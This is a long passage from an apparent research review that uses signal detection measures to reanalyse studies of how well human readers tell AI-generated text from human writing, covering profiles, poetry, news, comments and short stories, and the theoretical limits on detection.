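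The clearest predictor of skill was fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which Chein and colleagues measured with nine pattern-completion puzzles. Each additional puzzle solved was associated with a d′ about 0.09 higher. They call this association strong, and it is statistically very reliable, but the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.30, so puzzle scores account for about 9% of the variation in d′. Empathy did not predict d′. Heavy users of smartphones and social media mistook more AI texts for human ones. This could reflect either lower sensitivity or a criterion further towards "human", and the association with d′ was not significant (p = 0.083).

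Sensitivity was lower for science stories (average d′ = 0.21) than for general news (0.54), perhaps because most participants knew less about how people write about science.

The texts contained more evidence than the average participant used. A word-counting program scored the AI texts as more positive in tone, by about half a standard deviation. A reader who judged by this score alone would have a d′ of roughly 0.5, which is better than the participants' average. Length would have worked nearly as well, because the AI texts were about five words shorter. But tone did not predict how participants judged a text, and they recognised longer AI texts more often than shorter ones. The longer texts may have given them more evidence.

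### Profiles that readers agreed about

In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) found sensitivity much closer to zero. They ran six experiments with 4,600 people, using profiles from Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and users of a dating site. They trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, on thousands of real profiles and had the models write new ones. In the main experiments, each participant judged 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated.

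Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time in all three settings. Accuracy was 51.6% among people who could earn a bonus and 51.2% among people who were told after each answer whether it was correct. In the follow-up experiments, participants judged 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of real profiles to be human, which gives a d′ of 0.00 and a c of 0.04.

Unlike most studies that find no difference, this one is large enough to show that d′ is near zero. Each result in the main experiments is based on at least 6,000 judgements of at least 2,000 profiles, so the percentages are accurate to about one point either way.

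Yet the participants were not guessing at random. At least four out of five judges agreed that a profile was human in 23% of cases, compared with the 16% expected from random answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.067.

Valid cues strong enough to produce even a kappa as small as 0.067 would have raised accuracy noticeably. If all texts are equally easy and unbiased readers each get a share a of them right, two readers give the same answer with probability a² + (1 − a)². Since guessing would make them agree half the time, kappa is (2a − 1)². A kappa of 0.067 therefore requires an a of 0.63, equivalent to a d′ of 0.66. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that such agreement would imply an accuracy of 62% to 66%.

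The agreement must therefore have come from cues that participants shared but that did not distinguish AI-generated from human profiles. Suppose half the profiles of each kind mention family, and readers answer "AI" to 37% of those and to 63% of the others. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 50%, so d′ is zero. But kappa is again about 0.07, because readers react to mentions of family in the same way. In the regression model, the adjustments for texts (tⱼ) then vary while the slope (d′) is zero.

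Jakesch and colleagues then estimated how 15 features of a profile changed the odds that participants would call it AI-generated, and the odds that it actually was. An odds ratio above 1 in this selection means the feature raised the odds.

| Feature | Odds ratio for the answer "AI" | Odds ratio for being AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
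| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Words about family | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Participants interpreted repetition and nonsense correctly, though they gave repetition far too little weight. They associated grammatical problems, rare word pairs, long words and contractions with the wrong kind of author. They took words about family as a sign of a human author, but these words had no detectable connection with whether a human or an AI wrote the profile.

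A simple model shows how these reactions can cancel out. If a reader's impression is a weighted sum of cues, then

d′ = (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …) / σ.

Here w is the weight the reader gives a cue as a sign of AI, δ is how much more of that cue AI texts contain on average, and σ is the standard deviation of the impression within each class. Repetition adds to the sum, and grammatical problems subtract from it. Family words leave the sum unchanged but increase σ, so they weaken the valid evidence. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that readers who used only nonsense and repetition as cues would have been right 59% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46.

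The same reasoning implies that choosing AI texts with the features that readers associate with people could push d′ below zero. Jakesch and colleagues did this by training programs to predict participants' answers and keeping only the generated profiles predicted to be judged human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of real profiles. The hit rate falls to 0.34 while the false-alarm rate stays at 0.48, which gives a d′ of −0.36.

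The criterion c also rises, from 0.04 to 0.22, but only because the AI curve moved left, which shifted the neutral point left too. The false-alarm rate did not change, so participants did not become more willing to answer "human".

### Poems and sensitivity below zero

In Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry experiment, sensitivity was negative without any such selection. According to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), they took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, and the first five short poems ChatGPT 3.5 produced when asked to write in each poet's style. Each participant judged the ten poems for one poet. Smithsonian magazine puts the number of participants at 1,634, and *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, reports that they were right 46.6% of the time.

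With equal numbers of human and AI poems, 46.6% correct means that H is 0.068 lower than F. If participants had no bias, d′ is −0.17. Any bias makes d′ more negative, because the same difference between H and F corresponds to a larger difference in z-scores when the rates are closer to 0 or 1. With a c of 0.5 in either direction, d′ is −0.19, and with a c of 1 it is −0.28. The percentage correct does not determine c, but under the equal-variance model, bias alone cannot explain the low score.

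Random error in the answers is also an unlikely explanation for the negative d′, because there were more than 16,000 judgements. The sample of texts is much smaller, with 50 AI poems from one model and one style of prompt, so the negative value may not apply to AI poetry in general. One of the 50 was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, which ChatGPT had copied, but removing it would raise d′ by at most about 0.02.

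The AI and human poems were in fact easy to separate. Almost all of ChatGPT's had regular metre and simple rhymes, and most had four-line stanzas. Davis's proposed rule classifies a poem as AI-generated if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It classifies about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human poems correctly, for a d′ of 2.3. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. With that false-alarm rate of 15%, d′ would still be 2.2.

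The participants had strong evidence available but interpreted some of it backwards. Porter and Machery found that participants wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Most of them rarely read poetry, and they seem to have taken difficulty as a sign of a malfunctioning machine, although people wrote most of the difficult poems. In the weighted-sum model, difficulty is a cue with a positive w and a negative δ.

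Other poetry experiments have produced d′ values near zero. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 people each judged three poems by established poets and three by a language model writing under an invented name. They called 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems human. This gives a d′ of 0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.33 even if all 300 judgements are independent. The paper's claim that machine poetry is "indistinguishable" from human poetry is too strong, because the data are compatible with both a small ability to tell them apart and a reversal like Porter and Machery's.

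*Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) tested four readers on 600 classical Chinese poems each. The readers had studied such poetry for over ten years at school but were not poets. They classified 47% to 54% of the poems correctly, which corresponds to d′ values from −0.15 to 0.19 if they were unbiased. Each reader's d′ is accurate to about 0.2 either way, so the differences between readers could be due to chance.

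A score below 50% needs the same scrutiny as one above it. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* tested 37 children and reports that they scored significantly below chance on texts, with 47% correct. But the standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so the average is only about one standard error below 50%.

### Larger samples and reviews

The *TURING* experiment covers many more kinds of writing. After quality screening, Kalashnikova and colleagues had 7,943 judgements, or about 16 per text. Readers were correct about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.46. Their slight tendency to answer "human" hardly affects this conversion. Structured and factual formats were easier to judge than complex genres, and accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the text.

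The readers' reasons were again a poor guide to their accuracy. They could tick descriptions to justify an answer, and they tended to associate monotony and incoherence with AI, but using these descriptions had very little effect on how often they were right. Two automated detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same texts, equivalent to a d′ of about 2.35 if they made both kinds of error equally often.

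Ramos's review gives a gloomier impression, partly because of how it handles the numbers. Ramos found 22,541 records in the database Scopus, screened the 1,200 that Scopus ranked most relevant, and included 30 studies, four of which supplied two results each. The review counts participants and lists accuracies rather than computing a joint effect size, because the studies differed too much in design, medium, participants and definition of success. The closest it comes to a pooled result for text is an average accuracy of 58% for application statements and academic writing, weighted by the number of raters. For unbiased raters, this corresponds to a d′ of 0.40, the same as Chein and colleagues' average.

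Because Ramos's intervals depend on the number of raters, small studies can hardly ever be shown to exceed chance. In one study in the review, by Goodman and colleagues, two raters scored 97% and 99% on personal statements, but the interval for two raters who are right 98% of the time runs from about 33% to 100%. Fiedler and Döpke tested 63 university lecturers on academic texts in German. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, for a d′ of 0.53, but an interval based on 63 people runs from 48% to 72%. Neither result is among the two in 24 that were reliably above chance. One of those two comes from a study of Hungarian stories, in which 576 readers were 66% correct.

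The lowest accuracy in the review, 28%, may be a hit rate, since it is given as language instructors' chance of correctly identifying machine translations. A hit rate below 50% does not mean that detection is worse than chance. If the instructors also called 28% of the human translations machine-made, their d′ was zero and their c was 0.58. If they called only 5% of them machine-made, their d′ was about 1.06.

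*As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, combines results from 56 papers and 86,155 participants across audio, images, video and text. For text, the average accuracy across 15 results is 52%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 66%. If readers are unbiased, the ends of this interval correspond to d′ values of −0.64 and 0.82. That range includes every average from the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, Chein and colleagues, Porter and Machery, and Kalashnikova and colleagues. It is too wide to distinguish no ability from a moderate one.

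Across all media, Diel and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they interpret as a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (AI-generated content that seems real), "worse than chance", but their average accuracy is 55.5%. Both figures could be right if the 39% is a hit rate. The false-alarm rate would then be about 0.28, with a d′ of 0.31 and a c of 0.43. People would have some ability to detect fakes but would miss most of them because they lean towards answering "real". However, the two averages come from different sets of results, so this calculation shows only that they are compatible.

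### Testing the claim that people are at chance

Readers did far better than chance in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, recognising 112 of 160 AI answers and mistaking 6 of 160 human answers for AI. The table compares these rates with those from the other experiments for which both are available.

| Experiment | Correct | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
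| Jakesch and colleagues, ordinary profiles | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Jakesch and colleagues, selected profiles | 43% | 0.34 | 0.48 | −0.36 | 0.22 |
| *Creating a digital poet* | 51% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Chein and colleagues | 57% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Fiedler and Döpke | 60% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| *Chatbots versus retina specialists* | 83% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 0.63 |

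The criterion is positive in every row, so readers lean towards "human", but the lean is usually small. Moving the cut-off to the neutral point would raise accuracy from 83% to about 87% for the readers of medical answers, but by less than one percentage point in the other experiments. As a group, readers who score near 50% on single texts therefore do so because their sensitivity is low, not because they favour answering "human". Their sensitivity can be low partly because valid and misleading cues cancel out.

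"At chance" accurately describes Jakesch and colleagues' participants. It understates the ability of the readers studied by Chein and colleagues and by Kalashnikova and colleagues, and it leaves out the systematic error in Porter and Machery's experiment. It also doesn't show how individuals performed.

Much of this evidence concerns old models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 predate ChatGPT, Chein and colleagues and Porter and Machery used ChatGPT 3.5, and Diel and colleagues stopped searching for studies in October 2024. Even two of the 2026 papers in Ramos's review tested older models, ChatGPT-4 and GPT-4o.

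Laubrock's corpus includes chat messages by German students and imitations by two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate experiment, people told these apart with an AUC of 0.82, equivalent to a d′ of 1.29, although the corpus keeps only the first 25 words of each message. Some of the imitations had been revised based on students' comments about what still sounded like AI. Laubrock uses the AUC only to check that the texts are labelled correctly. If the AUC comes from averages over several readers, a single reader's d′ would be lower.

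This is well above the values for GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5, but the genres, languages and readers all differ, so the evidence does not show that each generation of models is harder to recognise, or easier. Jakesch and colleagues had trained their models on thousands of profiles of the kind the models were imitating, which may have removed the style that makes general-purpose chatbots recognisable in casual messages. People in 2026 have also seen far more AI writing than people in 2022 had.

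Longer texts, at least, contain plenty of evidence of who wrote them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one document at a time, averaging 751 words, and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated documents and misjudged one of 9,687 human documents in English. This gives a d′ of about 5.6, but the figure is very rough because it depends on a single false alarm. The documents came from 24 existing collections, many of which predate the newest models. None of the experiments with human readers used text by Gemini 4 Carbon or its contemporaries.

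## Studies that ask for ratings of naturalness or quality

Many studies ask readers how natural, fluent or good a text is, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, rather than who wrote it. Researchers in natural language generation, the field that builds programs to write text, adopted such ratings because most writing tasks have no single correct answer, so a program that counts the words an output shares with a human reference text will mark down a good paraphrase. In the 1990s, evaluators of machine translation had people rate fluency separately from faithfulness to the original. The E2E NLG Challenge of 2017, a contest for programs that described restaurants, defined naturalness as whether a native speaker could have produced the text.

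When programs wrote clumsily, asking raters how natural or good a text was came to almost the same thing as asking whether a person wrote it, because the usual sign of a machine was a mistake that no native speaker would make. Now a reader may correctly conclude that AI wrote a text because it is unusually smooth and well organised, and rate it higher for the same reason.

Readers can give human and AI-generated text equal ratings and still be able to tell them apart. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and separately rated how much they agreed with it. They identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time, and their agreement ratings showed no overall preference for either source.

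A graded rating of source, such as the four-point scale that Clark and colleagues used in 2021, is an authorship judgement with extra detail, not a rating of naturalness or quality.

### From naturalness ratings to a ROC curve

Suppose a generous rater and a strict rater each score 100 AI texts and 100 human texts for naturalness, from 1 (very stilted) to 5 (completely natural).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
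|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rater, AI texts | 16 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 23 | 3.26 |
| Generous rater, human texts | 2 | 5 | 9 | 24 | 60 | 4.35 |
| Strict rater, AI texts | 60 | 24 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1.65 |
| Strict rater, human texts | 23 | 27 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 2.74 |

Low ratings count as "AI" answers. If only a rating of 1 means "AI", the generous rater has a hit rate of 0.16 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Adding the 2s raises these to 0.31 and 0.07, adding the 3s to 0.50 and 0.16, and adding the 4s to 0.77 and 0.40. At the same four cutoffs, the strict rater has hit rates of 0.60, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.98 and false-alarm rates of 0.23, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.84. All eight points lie close to the curve for a d′ of 1, with the generous rater's mostly near its lower left end and the strict rater's mostly near its upper right.

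The AUC is 0.73 for both raters. Pairing each AI text with each human text gives 10,000 pairs. The generous rater gave the AI text the lower rating in 6,179 of them and tied the two in 2,306. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 7,332, or 0.73, and the strict rater's total is the same.

A fixed cut-off would make the raters look different. If ratings of 1 and 2 count as "AI", the generous rater is 62% correct with a c of 0.99, and the strict rater is 67% correct with a c of −0.50. Averages can also mislead when different people rate different texts. The strict rater's average for human texts is below the generous rater's average for AI texts, so a study that happened to give most of its human texts to strict raters could find that AI writes more naturally. Having every rater score both kinds of text prevents this.

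If the two raters had preferred the AI texts by the same margin, their AUC would be 0.27, and they would be distinguishing the texts just as well. An AUC of 0.5 is harder to interpret because it could mean that the raters perceive no difference, that they find the AI texts more fluent but duller, or that half prefer the AI texts and half the human texts.

### News texts rated for source and authenticity

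Studies can avoid confusing authorship with quality by asking about them separately. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had readers rate short news texts on two sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Whether AI wrote a text doesn't determine whether it is fake, since AI can write about real events and people can invent stories. The AI texts came from six models, including GPT-4o and some much smaller ones.

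Across 2,318 judgements by 1,054 participants, the source ratings of AI and human texts hardly differed. Cohen's d, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, was 0.04. Cohen's d is on the same scale as d′, so this corresponds to an AUC of 0.51. The average source rating for each model lay between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0 is "machine" and 1 is "human". A rater who cannot tell the texts apart could have any average, depending on response bias, although Loth and colleagues call the middle of the scale the chance level.

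Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell AI-generated text from human text. Their evidence is weaker than the number of judgements suggests, because about 98% of the texts were AI-generated. If the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 were of human texts, and d′ is uncertain by about 0.29 in either direction. That range nearly includes the d′ of 0.35 from Chein and colleagues' news experiment. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper says that each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five texts, which would mean more than 5,000 judgements, but the total it reports is lower.

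Because so few of the texts were human, someone who always answered "machine" would be right 98% of the time, so accuracy mostly measures how readily a person gives that answer. Participants who said they knew more about fake news judged the source more accurately (r = 0.35). Loth and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but these participants may just have been more inclined to answer "machine". Accuracy also improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, possibly for the same reason.

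The authenticity ratings for AI and human texts also overlapped almost completely. Loth and colleagues sorted the participants into "Skeptics", who gave everything low ratings, and "Believers", who trusted most of what they read. Like the strict and generous raters in the invented example, these groups differ in criterion. They may not be distinct types of people, because the sorting method splits any range of average ratings into as many groups as the analyst requests. After about 30 texts, accuracy fell and participants increasingly answered "fake", which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue. Part of that decline is probably due to a changing criterion, as with the factory inspectors who miss more faults late in a shift.

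### Seven AI comments and one human comment

Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, studied Japanese public comments on government policy. They had 403 people rate eight comments, one by a member of the public and one by each of seven language models, on a seven-point scale from "extremely AI-like" to "extremely human-like". They then counted ratings of 1 to 3 as "AI", 4 as "neither" and 5 to 7 as "human". The d′ values in the table compare each AI comment with the human one and treat "neither" as a response other than "AI".

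| Author of the comment | "AI" | "Neither" | "Human" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 56.8% | 11.7% | 31.5% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.8% | 13.9% | 30.3% | 0.20 |
| Perplexity | 52.9% | 12.4% | 34.7% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 12.9% | 44.4% | −0.13 |
| Gemini | 41.9% | 14.1% | 43.9% | −0.15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 33.3% | 11.7% | 55.1% | −0.38 |
| o1 | 25.6% | 15.1% | 59.3% | −0.60 |
| Person | 47.9% | 6.9% | 45.2% | |

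In the study by Zaitsu and colleagues, 56.8% of participants recognised Claude's comment and, according to the paper's table, 45.2% recognised the human one. The c for this pair is only −0.06. The paper's text mistakenly gives 31.5% for the human comment, which is the share who took Claude's comment for human. That figure would put c at about −0.3 and suggest that people were quick to answer "AI".

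With all seven AI comments pooled, the hit rate is 0.44 and the false-alarm rate is 0.48, which gives a d′ of −0.10 and a c of 0.10. If "neither" counts as "AI" instead, d′ is 0.06 and c is −0.15. The three-category AUC is 0.50. As a group, the participants therefore had no sensitivity and no clear bias, and the apparent lean towards "AI" comes from a misprinted percentage.

The study had enough readers to estimate each model's d′ to within about 0.17, so readers did find o1's comment more human than the person's. But each value compares one AI comment with the same human comment, and a more typical human comment could shift all seven values. Zaitsu and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are more deceptive, based on o1 fooling more people than GPT-4o did. That comparison uses only one comment from each model, and they acknowledge that the content of the comments may have influenced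 the ratings.

Participants were more confident about the human comment than about the AI ones and chose "neither" less often, yet they split almost evenly, with 193 answering "AI" and 182 "human". They seem to have noticed strong cues but disagreed about what the cues meant. The comments did contain usable evidence, because a program that counted function words, phrase patterns and pairs of word types correctly classified 99.8% of the 450 comments from which Zaitsu and colleagues chose these eight.

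A follow-up by Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, examined how 390 of the same people explained their decisions. A language model grouped the explanations by meaning, and the researchers interpreted the four resulting groups as strategies.

| Strategy | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition without a stated reason | 61 | 41% |
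| Style, such as wording and sentence endings | 65 | 43% |
| Syntax, such as conjunctions and links between sentences | 48 | 44% |
| Larger patterns, such as structure, repetition and originality | 216 | 45% |

Zaitsu and colleagues suggest that more elaborate strategies lead to better detection, but they count "neither" as wrong. Participants answered "neither" in about 12% of cases, so people who guessed the rest of the time would be about 44% correct, and every group is close to that figure. People who explain their judgments with "I don't know" may also choose "neither", the middle of the scale, more often, which would lower their accuracy even if they were as sensitive as everyone else. And because seven of the eight comments were AI-generated, a group could gain accuracy just by answering "AI" more often. Hit and false-alarm rates for each group would help to separate these explanations,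 although one human comment is little evidence about human writing in general.

The grouping is uncertain because the groups overlapped heavily, a different language model sorted the explanations differently, and each participant explained all eight judgements together, after making them.

### Short stories with true and false labels

Another problem with ratings of quality is that readers' beliefs about the author can affect them. In August 2026, *Judgment and Decision Making* published experiments on this by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told participants, sometimes falsely, that a person or an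 AI had written their story. Participants then rated its quality and how engaging and absorbing it was.

On average, the ChatGPT stories scored higher for both quality and engagement. Stories labelled as human also scored higher than stories labelled as AI, whoever had written them. AI stories with a human label scored highest, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Separate advantages from the text and the label would together produce this result. The preprint *Bot or not* describes the same pattern and gives 1,498 participants for the rating experiment.

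The experiment used only three AI stories, so it provides little evidence about AI fiction in general. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as those by human authors but less engaging. In that study, people also gave poor ratings to stories they believed were AI-generated, including human-written ones.

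Sears and Weisberg tested detection in two further experiments with 905 participants in total. Each participant read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and picked the human one. About 40% chose correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other, which correspond to forced-choice d′ values of −0.36 and 0.07.

The readers who produced the 40% result probably saw a difference between the texts and misinterpreted it. Even with only 100 participants in that experiment, 40% would be two standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. The Star instead presents the result as a sign that people are increasingly unable to spot AI writing, and *Bot or not* describes participants as no better than chance.

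The quality ratings suggest that readers who enjoy the AI story more, and who assume that people write better stories than machines do, will pick the AI story as the human one. Porter and Machery explained their poetry results similarly, as their participants rated AI poems more highly for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The 52% in the other experiment shows that this does not happen every time, and one unusually appealing AI story or one unusually odd human story might have produced the 40%.

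In experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2024), raters recruited online compared human and AI versions of rephrased paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive writing. The raters did not distinguish between the two kinds of text when they were unlabelled, but when labels were shown, they favoured the text marked as human by more than 30%, even if the researchers had swapped the labels. For the rephrased paragraphs, raters were asked which version was more readable. An even split on that question shows that they had no shared preference, but they might still have been able to tell which version was AI-generated.

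Swapping labels makes it possible to measure the effects of the text and the label separately. Let q be the advantage of the human text and λ the advantage of carrying the human label, both in standard deviations of perceived quality. The share of raters who choose the human text is Φ((q + λ)/√2) when the labels are true and Φ((q − λ)/√2) when they are swapped. Calling these shares P₁ and P₂,

q = [z(P₁) + z(P₂)]/√2 and λ = [z(P₁) − z(P₂)]/√2.

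If 65% choose the human text with true labels and 35% choose it with swapped labels, q is 0 and λ is 0.54. The label then influences choices as much as a difference in quality of about half a standard deviation.

### Whether a label changes the reading or only the rating

A reader who learns that AI wrote a story may enjoy it less. Or the reader may enjoy it just as much but think that a machine's work deserves a lower mark. In signal detection terms, the label moves the distribution of impressions in one case and the cut-offs between ratings in the other. For a story of average appeal m, the chance of a rating of at least 4 is

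P(rating of 4 or 5) = Φ(m + λ − k),

where k is the cut-off between 3 and 4, and λ is now the effect of the label on enjoyment. Raising λ by 0.3 has exactly the same effect as lowering k by 0.3. If the label shifts all the cut-offs equally, no number of ratings can distinguish the two explanations.

*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* gives an example of such a shift. Participants rated their empathy with personal stories written by people and by ChatGPT, with or without being told who wrote them.

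| | Human stories | AI stories | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stories from an existing collection, author hidden | 4.01 | 3.83 | −0.18 |
| AI stories from an existing collection, author disclosed | 4.10 | 3.61 | −0.49 |
| AI stories based on the participant's own story, author hidden | 3.96 | 4.30 | 0.34 |
| AI stories based on the participant's own story, author disclosed | 3.93 | 4.02 | 0.09 |

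Disclosure lowered the AI stories' relative score by 0.31 points when they were less moving than the human ones and by 0.25 points when they were more moving. Most of the drop came from raters scoring the AI stories lower, and ratings of the human stories changed little. A roughly constant penalty fits the equation well, but a change in either λ or k could produce it.

The penalty is also persistent. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* quotes Justin Berg, who co-authored a series of experiments on AI-generated creative writing in which readers enjoyed identical texts less when they believed AI was involved. Changing the story's perspective, humanising the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the effect. Persistence alone doesn't show that the reading experience changed, since people may believe just as firmly that machine writing deserves less credit.

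Behaviour offers better evidence because it does not depend on how people use a rating scale. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a story labelled as human or AI-generated. They collected ratings and measured how much money and work participants would give to read the rest. ChatGPT had written the story in the style of the fiction author Jason Brown. People rated it lower when it had the AI label, but BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?*, a summary by the researchers, reports that most spent the same amount of time and money on it under either label. This suggests that the label mainly affected what people said about the story. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone may want to know how a story ends without thinking it well written, and payments may vary too much to reveal a small loss of enjoyment.

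Changing when readers see the label would be a more direct test. One group would see it before reading, another after finishing the story but before rating it, and a third not at all. The late label cannot affect the reading itself, so if it lowers ratings as much as the early one, the penalty can be explained without a change in the reading experience, although readers might still reinterpret what they remember. If only the early label lowers ratings, it probably changed how people read. Comparing both the AI and human labels with no label would show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them.

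Researchers could also pay participants for accurately predicting the average rating from readers who saw no label. People who liked the story but marked it down on principle could earn more by predicting a higher rating than they gave. People who enjoyed the story less because of the label would find this harder, since they would not know how much they would have liked it without the label.

Researchers can also give readers a task with correct answers, such as finding contradictions planted in half of the passages. Suppose that readers who see a human label report a contradiction in 60% of the altered passages and 20% of the intact ones, which gives a d′ of 1.09. With an AI label, they report one in 75% of the altered passages. If their reports for intact passages also rise, to 34%, d′ is unchanged and the label has only made them more willing to report contradictions. If those reports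 stay at 20%, d′ rises to 1.52, and the label has made them better at telling altered passages from intact ones.

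## Paired comparisons that test whether the text or the reader is at fault

A reader's d′ may be near zero because the texts contain no evidence of their origin, or because the reader misses the evidence they contain. We cannot tell which from the reader's answers alone, because d′ depends on both the texts and the reader. If a classifier, a language model or another person can separate the same AI-generated and human texts well, the evidence is there and the reader has missed it.

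### The limit that the texts set

Suppose a detector knew exactly how probable every possible text x is as the work of a person, p(x), and as the work of a machine, m(x). If both sources are equally common, its best policy is to name the more probable one. It errs only when the text came from the less probable source, so each possible text adds half the smaller of p(x) and m(x) to the error rate. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the limit on all detectors from this setup. It depends on the total variation distance between the two sources, which is half the sum of their differences over all possible texts:

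TV = ½ Σ |m(x) − p(x)|.

TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. The probability that the distributions share, which is the sum of the smaller values, is 1 − TV. The smallest possible error rate is therefore (1 − TV)/2, and

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F. If a fifth of AI texts contain a giveaway and the rest are indistinguishable from human texts, TV is 0.2, and no reader's balanced accuracy can exceed 60%. For two bell curves of equal width, TV is 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, so a d′ of 1 corresponds to a TV of 0.38.

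Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, express the same limit through the ROC curve. The hit rate cannot exceed F + TV, so the AUC cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 for a TV of 0.1. This is an upper bound, although they treat it as the AUC of the best detector. A detector reaches it only if a tenth of the AI texts and a tenth of the human texts are unmistakable and all the others are equally likely to come from either source. Two bell curves with the same TV give an AUC of 0.57.

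Nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) between real human and AI prose, because nobody knows the two distributions. But any judge's accuracy gives a lower bound. Sampling error aside, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 75% shows that TV is at least 0.5. A judge with 25% shows the same, since reversing every answer would give 75%. A judge at 50% shows nothing about TV, because a better judge might still tell the texts apart.

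The limit also depends on how much text the judge sees. Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV approaches 1 as the judge receives more independent texts from the same source, and that the number needed is on the order of 1/TV². For example, if two bell curves have a TV of 0.1, the best accuracy on one text is 55% and d′ is 0.25. d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent texts, so 100 texts give a d′ of 2.5 and an accuracy of 90%. With a TV of 0.05, the same accuracy would take 400 texts.

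Similar arithmetic applies within a text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) shows that the length a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average difference per token (a word or part of a word). In one example, a detector that works on 200 tokens would need about 1,100 to catch 80% of AI texts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Those rates correspond to a d′ of 2.49. If the evidence varies equally in both classes, the d′ at 200 tokens is about 1.06, so no cut-off can achieve both rates at that length.

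Extra text helps less when it repeats the same evidence. Schnell points out that more text cannot make an ideal detector worse, but its errors are not guaranteed to approach zero. He also stresses that human writing has no single distribution, which matters for Chakraborty and colleagues' example of a social media account with many posts. Their calculation treats each post as an independent draw from all human writing, but the posts come from one person. If that person writes like a chatbot, later posts will probably look like a chatbot's too.

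### People judging GPT-4 and GPT-5

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, had people and language models judge the same texts and trained a classifier on them. The texts were answers to the Strange Stories test, which presents short scenes involving deception, irony, persuasion or misunderstanding and asks about a character's thoughts or actions. For GPT-4, they took human and AI answers to eight stories from an earlier study, and for GPT-5 they collected new answers from people and the model. They kept only fully correct answers, so that judges could not identify the source from a misunderstanding of the story. They paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

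The 3,824 participants each judged one pair. Half were asked to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. They also rated their confidence and explained their choice. Four people saw each combination of pair, task and order.

Zhao and colleagues computed z(H) − z(F), treating pairs in which the target came first as the signal, and did not divide the result by √2. The "Single-text d′" column below gives the values after that division.

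| AI answers by | Task | Reported d′ | Single-text d′ | Pairs right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
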